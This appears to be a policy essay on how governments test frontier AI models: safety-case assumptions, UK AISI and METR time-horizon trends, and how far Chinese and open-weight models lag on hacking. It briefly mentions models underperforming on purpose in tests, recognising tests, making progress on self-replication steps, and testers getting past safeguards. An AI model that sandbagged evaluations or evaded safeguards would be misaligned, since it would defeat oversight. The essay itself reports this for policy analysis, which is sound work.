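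Predictions about future models need further assumptions. Suppose a developer plans to stop when a model shows an early sign of some dangerous ability. The plan works only if the sign appears before the ability does, and far enough ahead for the next round of tests to catch it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can rigorously justify either assumption yet.

Under one proposal, regulators would make developers publish their assumptions and justify each one, except where publication would be dangerous. Outside experts would then review the justifications. If a test showed too much danger, or the justifications were inadequate, development would have to stop.

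Elicitation shows why the justification can depend on the threat. To check whether criminals could use a model for hacking, testers can give themselves advantages that most criminals lack, such as a version without safety training and permission to train it further. If the testers fail, customers with monitored access will probably fail too, but this stops being true if someone steals the model. To check whether a model could do serious damage on its own initiative, testers have to get close to the limit of what it can do, because there is no human attacker to outdo, and the model may be underperforming on purpose. In 2024 it was unclear how anyone could justify assuming that they had succeeded, and doing so is probably even harder now that models recognise tests more often.

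Taken literally, the proposal could stop nearly all work on the most advanced models. Barnett and Thiergart may be content with that, but most legislators would not be. Under a weaker rule, a developer could use a test as evidence of safety only if it could justify the assumptions, and would otherwise have to rely on its safeguards. The EU's Code partly does this. It requires developers to explain their assumptions about how people will use the model, state when their safety argument would fail, and allow a margin for weak elicitation, but it does not specify that one unjustified assumption defeats the argument.

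Declared assumptions are also easier to enforce than scores. If a developer's safety argument assumes that customers cannot retrain the model, and the developer later sells a retraining service, a regulator can use the company's price list to prove that the assumption no longer holds.

### Voluntary testing in Britain

Britain has experienced government testers but no law on advanced models for them to enforce. UK AISI tests models with developers' permission. After the Zero Energy result, the government could tell hospitals and companies to improve their defences, but UK AISI had no power to make OpenAI change its product.

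A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come first, according to "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (Business Quarter, December 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks ("We need to draw a line in the sand", UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026).

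This order has some merit. Most leading developers are American, and they might share less with UK AISI if every finding could lead to a fine. Voluntary access has also worked well so far, judging by the number of flaws that developers credit the institute with finding. But a developer can withdraw its cooperation whenever it expects a bad result, and an agreed principle would not give the testers a right to see the model. Parliament could grant that right in a short bill and leave the harder question of what counts as too dangerous to the international talks.

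### How the tests go wrong

The most common failure is likely to be compliance only on paper. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that SB 53's regular summaries could become a formality, since companies have to file them even when nothing has changed. The summaries will help only if the Office of Emergency Services analyses them.

The EU Code's rules on who manages risk inside a company have a similar problem. They list four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses what these mean in law and provides a detailed checklist. An inspector can use a checklist to find out whether someone holds each responsibility, but not whether that person would stop a launch. The inspector would learn more by asking which test result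 would have changed the last release decision and comparing the answer with the company's records from before the test.

A test can also become part of the law after it has stopped being informative. If a statute named the saturated test from the earlier example, a positive result would barely change the probability of danger, so a regulator could not use it to justify an order. Changing the statute might take years. The EU avoids naming tests by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods, which keeps the rule current but leaves room for dispute over what the state of the art was on a given day.

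One part of the Code is still vulnerable to benchmark saturation. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that counts as a safe reference. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks. When both models get almost every question right, their scores match even if the new one is much more capable. The developer must also have no other reason to expect more risk, so an honest company should notice the difference. To enforce that condition against a less honest company, the regulator would have to prove what the company could have foreseen.

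Finally, a regulator may be unable to check a result because it cannot access the model. ARI expects California to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the law's basic approach, in which companies choose their own safety practices and the government verifies their claims, but concludes that the state needs to strengthen the system for evaluating models. California has started to do this with one new law that creates state-approved auditors and another that will require auditors to register from 2029, though neither makes a developer hire one, as Moses explains. In September, Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification.

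The AI Office can demand access itself but has few staff to use it. The Code may help by requiring developers to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Developers cannot normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The AI Office could use these findings as a second set of results if the evaluators record their methods well enough for others to repeat them.

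## Tracking capability trends for ministers and legislators

Regulators can only enforce existing laws, and the ministers and legislators who can change those laws work slowly compared with the pace of AI progress. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it. At the rate UK AISI estimated in early 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete grows about fifteenfold in that time. A legislator who had studied a test of the best model before voting would know very little about the models the law will cover.

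Replacing old computers in hospitals or training thousands of security staff takes years, so ministers who pay for these defences have to start well before the danger arrives. To decide when to start, they need to know how fast models are improving, which they can't tell from a single model's score.

### How to measure the rate

UK AISI and METR both measure progress with time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers first record how long human experts take on tasks that range from a few seconds to several hours or more. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which it drops to, say, 50%. A common choice of curve is:

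$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ describes how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours at 50% success has a horizon of only two hours at 80%. Anyone who quotes a horizon should therefore give the success rate with it.

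To get a trend, testers run many models on the same tasks and plot the horizons of the best ones against their release dates. They fit an exponential curve and read off the doubling time. The testing setup has to stay constant, because if newer models get better tools or more computing power than older ones had, part of the apparent progress comes from the change in setup.

Estimates of how long tasks take humans are often rough, because paying experts to spend days on a task is expensive. If testers overestimate the length of every task by half, every horizon comes out 50% too long, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertain human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in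 either direction. Ministers can therefore put more trust in METR's estimate of how fast horizons are growing than in its estimate of how long they are.

Errors that affect only some of the tasks or models are more serious. If METR hired stronger experts for the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and progress would seem slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. METR had already fixed a different mistake, which made progress seem faster than it was. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' less. METR also warns there that the results depend more on modelling choices as models approach the top of the task set.

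Testers therefore need to add longer tasks before the best models can do nearly all the old ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* acknowledged that most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, so its staff had to build new ones. Unless testers run several models on both the old and new tasks, they can't tell whether a jump in the curve comes from the models or from the change of tasks.

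### UK AISI's first trends report

UK AISI began testing leading models in November 2023. For two years it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems. (The US government went the other way six months later, when officials told CAISI to stop publishing.)

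The models date from 2022 to October 2025. Testers usually ran each task ten times per model, and most charts show the best result so far. The charts don't name models or companies. This suits a minister, who can decide how much to spend on hospital security without knowing whose model is ahead. Developers may also be more willing to share unreleased models if the results won't appear in a public ranking. But outsiders can't check the figures model by model, and a company choosing between two products learns almost nothing.

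| What UK AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks completed | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Length of hacking task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Hour-long software tasks completed | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
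| Expert time needed to get past a leading model's biological safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for another model released six months later |

In biology, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts at troubleshooting experiments. UK AISI also ran an uplift study in which people without a scientific background wrote plans for a laboratory procedure on viruses. Those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This result is closer to a health minister's concerns than an exam score is, but it is a single measurement and can't show a rate of change until someone repeats the study with later models.

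The safeguards row isn't a trend either, because it compares only two systems. UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and much less progress outside biology and among open-weight models. More capable models were not noticeably better at resisting attacks. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* nevertheless called the change from minutes to hours "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, though it mentioned that protection varies across companies. A minister who projected that improvement into the future might conclude that developers would soon solve the problem by themselves.

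UK AISI warned that its report "should not be read as a forecast". Taken strictly, this would make the report of little use to a minister, since laws and budgets can only affect the future. The post about the five key findings gave more practical advice, which was that the trends might stop but readers should take seriously the possibility that they would continue.

### From eight months to under five

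The December report put the doubling time for hacking tasks at roughly eight months, as an upper bound. By February 2026, UK AISI had revised this to 4.7 months at an 80% success rate. It published the new estimate in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Part of the change is probably a real acceleration. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared in late 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress also sped up on several other measures around then. But the choice of period may also matter. The new estimate starts in late 2024, while the December report's chart went back to early 2023 and so included the slower progress before reasoning models.

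The tasks ask a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. Experts completed more than a third of them while being timed, and UK AISI used experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. When the institute left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that the result depends little on any one model. It could still depend on the choice of tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. If those six suit AI models unusually well, the longest estimated horizons will be too high.

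Two new models then did far better than the trend predicted. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. UK AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or a new and faster trend. Its tasks had also become too easy to show where these models start to fail, so the upper error bars on the models' horizons are very wide.

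### The cap on computing effort

UK AISI allowed each model at most 2.5 million tokens (words or fragments of words) per task. Without a cap, the models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon. The cap also holds older and newer models to the same limit, so a rise in the curve reflects what a model can do within that limit.

This budget is small. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its simulated company networks and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed the sixth long task with the cap but succeeded every time without it.

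The understatement is acceptable for a minister who wants to know the rate. In a release test it would be a serious fault, because a developer has to rule out what an attacker could achieve, and an attacker can buy more tokens. A developer that used the capped result could conclude that GPT-5.5 was unreliable at a task it can always do.

The cap may also distort the rate. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a low cap holds them back more, and the true doubling time could be shorter than 4.7 months. Better supporting software also lets a model do more with a fixed token budget. In one experiment for the December report, UK AISI's best software reached the same success rate with about 13% of the tokens. The institute now uses simple software with every model to keep the comparison fair. A second trend line with a much larger budget, on harder tasks, would show how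 far the capped line has fallen behind.

### How much warning a trend gives

UK AISI's example of a horizon is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025. The institute estimated that this model would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, under the token cap. Suppose a minister wants to complete a defence programme before that horizon reaches eight hours, roughly a day's work for an expert. The number of doublings is:

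$$\log_2\left(\frac{480}{16}\right) = \log_2 30 \approx 4.9$$

That takes about 39 months if each doubling takes eight months, and 23 if each takes 4.7. To find the latest starting date, the minister subtracts the time the programme needs:

| Length of programme | Latest start, with doubling every 8 months | Latest start, with doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | In 27 months | In 11 months |
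| 30 months | In 9 months | 7 months ago |
| 48 months | 9 months ago | 25 months ago |

The new estimate matters most for the 30-month programme. A minister who believed the first rate could leave that programme until the next budget, but at the second rate it is already late. Under either estimate, the four-year programme should start immediately and the one-year programme can wait, so better measurement would not change those decisions. A more precise doubling time is therefore most useful to someone whose plans take about two to three years, as many government programmes do.

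Both estimates would have been much too slow in this case. Mythos Preview's perfect score on the long tasks suggests that the 80% horizon had passed eight hours by May 2026, within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release. That score rests on only six tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released, which would make the jump look bigger than it was. Even so, a minister who had planned around the 23-month figure would have had far less time than expected.

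The range of 4.1 to 5.0 months would have been little help, since it gives dates between 20 and 25 months away. It measures how well the curve fits past models and is very little guide to whether the next model will follow the curve. A minister could allow for this by taking the cheap early steps of a long programme straight away, such as surveying which hospital systems need replacing, and delaying the expensive ones until the evidence is stronger.

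### Why METR's figure is different

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At that doubling rate, the growth in the example above would take less than 18 months.

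Using METR's figure in a plan for cyber defence would be a mistake, though, because METR's tasks are mostly software work, while UK AISI's are all hacking. METR's headline figures are also for a 50% success rate, while UK AISI's new estimate is for 80%. The two groups test different selections of models, at different times and with different budgets. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may skip some releases because its capacity is limited.

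A fairer comparison uses the same period and success rate. UK AISI did this in May with METR's data and got a doubling time of 4.2 months for software, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included, compared with its own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking. The similar doubling times give some reason to think that the speed of progress isn't peculiar to one set of tasks, but they don't make the horizons comparable. A model with a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks may do much better or worse on an intrusion that takes a human expert 27 hours.

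A computer can check the results of software and hacking tasks, unlike those of much other work, which makes both well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that AI progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR added some tasks that call for judgement to its November update, and models did worse on them. One task was to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

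Real jobs seem to involve a lot of this harder work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

This objection is strong against using METR's chart to plan for unemployment, but weaker for cyber defence. An attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked, and can try again if it hasn't, so even a 50% success rate is alarming. A labour minister and a security minister should therefore look at different trends, and nobody yet measures the labour minister's trend well.

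### A shared account of the evidence

Legislators have little time to work out which of these trends applies to a bill. The *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis for governments, does some of this work for them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD give technical feedback. UK AISI and the Canadian institute Mila provide the secretariat.

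Because the report endorses no policy, governments that disagree about regulation can accept the same facts, though legislators who want to be told what to do may be disappointed. An opposition party will also find the report harder to dismiss than one company's test.

Its weakness for tracking trends is the time it takes to produce. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows about sixfold in a year, so an annual volume can be seriously out of date before the next one appears. Its writers began publishing shorter updates in 2025. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing severe risks, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and that attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. A legislator considering whether to make such frameworks compulsory needs to know both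 that companies can write them and that safeguards still often fail.

### Designing a test for policymakers

Synthesizing results can't make an irrelevant test useful. Wei (2025) advises testers to consider their audience when they choose what to measure, how to measure it and how to present it. The advice comes from *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk prepared by Ella Guest, Wei's colleague at the think tank RAND.

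The first choice, which ability to test, is the hardest. Wei recommends testing one that policymakers already care about and can do something about, even if it is not the most worrying one in isolation. For instance, a result about biology might bear on the Biological Weapons Convention, and others on export controls. This makes action more likely, but if every tester followed the advice, nobody would look for dangers that policymakers hadn't heard of. Wei partly allows for this by suggesting that testers can also propose new policies.

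RAND describes a ladder of assessment methods, each more realistic and more expensive than the last: multiple-choice questions, open questions, long tasks with many steps, and uplift studies. Tracking a trend requires testing many models many times, which favours the cheaper methods. An uplift study every year or so could then check that the cheaper tests still track something that matters.

Wei expects a policymaker to spend perhaps a minute on a one-page summary and complains that many evaluations just produce a number. A minister can't tell from "doubling every 4.7 months" whether an eight-hour horizon endangers a water company or only a badly run website. UK AISI's tests can't settle this either, because they don't show how the models would do against well-defended systems. Testers could help by explaining what the horizon would mean for one kind of target, what an attack would cost and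 how long the owners would need to improve their defences.

Wei also warns of the "boiling frog", in which small increases in danger add up to a large one without anybody reacting. Comparing each model only with the one before it makes this more likely. The remedy is to also compare every model with models from a fixed date or with a fixed threshold, which a trend line makes easy.

A single demonstration can be easier to understand than a trend. In one test for *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. Development alone used about $25 worth of tokens. Ministers and legislators can see from this that app stores should expect a flood of submissions. But such a test can't replace a trend, because the internet changes and results on the same task a year later are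 no longer comparable.

### Who has acted on the trend

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) said the findings would inform policy decisions but did not name any. According to the press release, the report was not meant to make recommendations. Neither document identifies a law, budget or programme that depends on the doubling time, so an effect on legislation or spending has yet to be shown. Policy analysts often cite METR's well-known chart, but those citations do not show that it changed a decision.

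The evidence is somewhat better for official guidance. UK AISI says that it tracks the rate to help governments prepare, and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises businesses. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). They based this warning on the pace of change and issued it about a month after UK AISI published its faster estimate, but the wording doesn't show whether that estimate influenced them.

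In November, the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials pointed to the surge in software flaws that companies were finding and fixing. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them.

The clearest response followed a single result, the solving of the Zero Energy network by OpenAI's models. On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It wanted organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). None of the advice was new, as fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* points out, but the NCSC wanted people to follow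 it faster. It also warned that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

That last warning uses a rate of change to answer a practical question, which is how often a company should redo its analysis. Still, the guidance was a response to a milestone, the kind of event that happens on a particular day and makes the news. A trend gives a minister no special reason to act this week instead of next month.

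A government could create such a reason by deciding in advance what it would do at a given rate. The Treasury might agree, for example, to bring forward spending on hospital security if the estimated doubling time was below six months in two successive estimates. If such a rule had been in place in December 2025, the February revision would have counted as the first of the two, and the decision to bring the spending forward would have depended on the next estimate.

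## Measuring how far foreign and open-weight models lag

UK AISI's trend lines follow the best models, which have consistently been closed. But many decisions depend on how soon other models catch up. A hospital has to worry about criminals who can download a capable model and remove its safeguards, while a trade official wants to know how far China is behind the United States. The usual measure for both is capability lag, which is how many months earlier a leading model reached another model's current level. Published estimates for 2026 range from about two months to eight, even for a single model.

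### From test scores to months

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the best US models. It used an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

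$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, so nobody has to set the difficulties by hand. A task counts as hard if strong models tend to fail it.

CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the ratio of their odds is:

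$$10^{(1260 - 800)/400} = 10^{1.15} \approx 14$$

On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 14 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time.

This ratio applies to a single task. Total scores on a benchmark differ by less, because most benchmarks include some tasks that both models can do and some that neither does reliably. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of three kinds of task:

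| Kind of task | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 99.5% |
| Medium | 50% | 93% |
| Hard | 7% | 50% |
| Whole benchmark | 50% | 81% |

The odds of success over the whole benchmark differ only about fourfold. On CAISI's real hacking benchmark, DeepSeek V4 scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, about a fivefold difference in odds. Percentage gaps are even less informative near the top of the scale. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind. On one of CAISI's maths exams, DeepSeek V4 was also three percentage points behind GPT-5.5 (96% against 99%), but it got four times as many questions wrong.

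To convert a gap in points into months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, those that beat every earlier model from the same country, and compares the dates at which the two lines reach the same score. One can check the result by finding an older US model with a similar score. For DeepSeek V4 this was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

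If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the US frontier rose by 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek V4's score equals only about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests affects the estimated lag much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old.

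A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If the leader improved half as fast, the same 460-point gap would equal a lag of 17 months. If the Chinese and US frontiers both speed up, the gap in points can widen while the lag in months stays the same, so a report that the gap is "widening" needs to specify whether it is measured in points or months.

### Disputes over CAISI's tests

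One objection is that outsiders can't rerun all of the tests. DeepSeek V4 did particularly badly on PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI wrote and keeps private. Its results there look quite different from those on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark. (The figures for GLM-5.2, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).)

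| Model | Public benchmark | Private benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |

The Chinese models nearly match Opus 4.6 on the public tasks but are far behind on the private ones. One explanation is that their developers trained them on the public tasks or very similar ones. Another is that PortBench tests a different skill, translating whole programs from one language to another, and these models are worse at it. CAISI's figures don't show which explanation is right. New private tasks in the same style as the public ones would help, because a model whose public score came from such training would do worse on them.

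Secrecy prevents such practice, but it also means readers have to trust that CAISI ran the test fairly. To earn this trust, CAISI used the settings that the developers recommended and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science exam to rule out errors in its setup. For GLM-5.2's maths exams, it used a special prompt from Z.ai that raised the scores by 5–10%.

CAISI also states that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. This is a good answer to the accusation of cherry-picking, and DeepSeek could not say the same of the benchmarks in its own report, but it doesn't show that CAISI's set was balanced. By July, the set no longer included any test of abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek V4 had scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79%. The change probably favoured Chinese models, if anything, so it is no sign of bias against them, but it makes the May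 and July lags harder to compare.

The abstract reasoning test had a lot of influence in May because CAISI gives each domain equal weight and this was the only test in its domain in the DeepSeek report. It counted for a fifth of the total. Three maths exams, on which DeepSeek V4 nearly tied with GPT-5.5, shared another fifth. Someone who cared about maths would give it more weight and get a shorter lag. No actual decision-maker is equally interested in hacking, maths, abstract puzzles, science and software, though equal weights are easy to defend as a neutral choice.

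A more serious problem is that the formula gives each model a single ability score, which assumes that a model better than another at some tasks is better at all of them by the same factor. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 contradict this. Overall, the model was about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. On hacking, it was level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of four months. CAISI found this difference because it had fitted a separate statistical model to the hacking benchmarks. A security agency that used the overall figure would have overestimated the lag in hacking by two months.

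Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era and that no single set can measure models from every era. Item response theory partly solves this problem because it can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models took both tests. CAISI includes older benchmarks in its calculation for this reason. But these comparisons still rely on the assumption that all the tests measure a single ability, which becomes harder to believe as the tests change from exam questions to tasks that take hours.

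Other organisations get different results. CAISI's chart shows China losing ground, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. The Decoder objects to this discrepancy in *China is falling behind in the AI race* and suspects CAISI of a political agenda. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026. The gap was about 8 points on its index, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so converting points to months using OpenAI's models alone would double Epoch AI's lag.

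Epoch AI and CAISI also compare different groups. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones from any country, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. The groups overlap because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. But Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models.

### What the same ability costs

A model that is eight months behind may still be the better purchase. CAISI found only one US model, GPT-5.4 mini, that performed about as well as DeepSeek V4 on public benchmarks without costing much more per token. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper in five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

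The range is wide partly because the two companies price input and output differently. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input ($1.74 per million tokens against $0.75) but less for output ($3.48 against $4.50). A task that involves reading long documents and writing short answers therefore costs relatively more with DeepSeek. The comparison also leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which matters to a buyer who has to pay for them.

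Prices also affect what attackers can do. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. For the price of one run with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4. The extra attempts would help a lot if the model succeeds occasionally, but not at a step it can never complete. Measuring the lag with equal numbers of tokens, as CAISI does, can therefore overstate how far behind a cheap model is for an attacker with a fixed budget.

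### The joint test of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published the results of two tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. In the other, they had to complete 32 steps in a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

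| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the exploit benchmark | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with the most severe kind of exploit | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The US average on the exploit benchmark and GLM-5.2's count of severe exploits come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

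The most worrying result, which these averages don't show, is that Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of its ten attempts. The two best models did so in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting through at least once. With only ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so it did not show how the model would do against a well-protected company.

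The overall hacking score was very uncertain too, because it came from the exploit benchmark alone. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. If they had waited for the weights, they could have run the full set of tests, but defenders would have had the result only after attackers had the model.

Kimi K3 attempted attacks despite its safeguards, while the testers had switched off the filters that the public versions of the US models have. This is the right comparison for finding out which country's models are more capable. Finding out which models help criminals most would require leaving the filters on, and the order might then be different. In CAISI's earlier test of safeguards, which used the public versions of US models, GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of ten exploit-development tasks.

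US officials emphasised how far behind Kimi K3 was. CAISI's web page begins with the finding that the model "performs significantly below" the leaders, and mentions the completed network only near the end. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of having access to restricted Nvidia chips and of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the result. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Fable's answers would pick up programming and general knowledge but little about hacking.

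That is plausible, but the test can't confirm it, because Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gave a different impression of Chinese models. It listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons US companies adopt them, and argued that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. A large gap makes US policy look successful and a small one makes new measures look urgent, so it matters which tests an official cites.

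CAISI also published two assessments of Chinese models on its own after the June instruction to stop, one of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and one of the newer GLM-5.3 on 17 September.

### The open-weight gap in hacking

UK AISI measured the lag in hacking by finding the closed model that did about as well as each open-weight one and counting the months between their release dates, rather than by fitting a common scale. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier and DeepSeek V4 matched one from five months earlier. In a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. UK AISI summarised this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

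This method is easier to follow than CAISI's and doesn't need a trend line, but its precision depends on how often companies release models. The summary also slightly understates how far DeepSeek V4 lags. In the network, DeepSeek V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking in its time, so DeepSeek V4's lag there was more than seven months.

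Clark, in *Import AI 465*, connects the larger gap in the network to a broader impression that open-weight models look strong on narrow tests but generalise less well. UK AISI is more cautious, because it has fewer networks than short tasks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The reason matters to defenders because, if these models lack only persistence, better supporting software could close much of the gap without a new model. UK AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full ability, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

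The closed models that UK AISI matched with open-weight models all came out before the jump in hacking ability seen with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The institute therefore warned that its figure could not predict when open-weight models would make the same jump.

Z.ai provided a test of this within weeks. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That was about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) consider both models able to build complete attacks on their own. The researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of attempts with simple techniques, so Z.ai's two-week delay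 does not seem to have achieved much.

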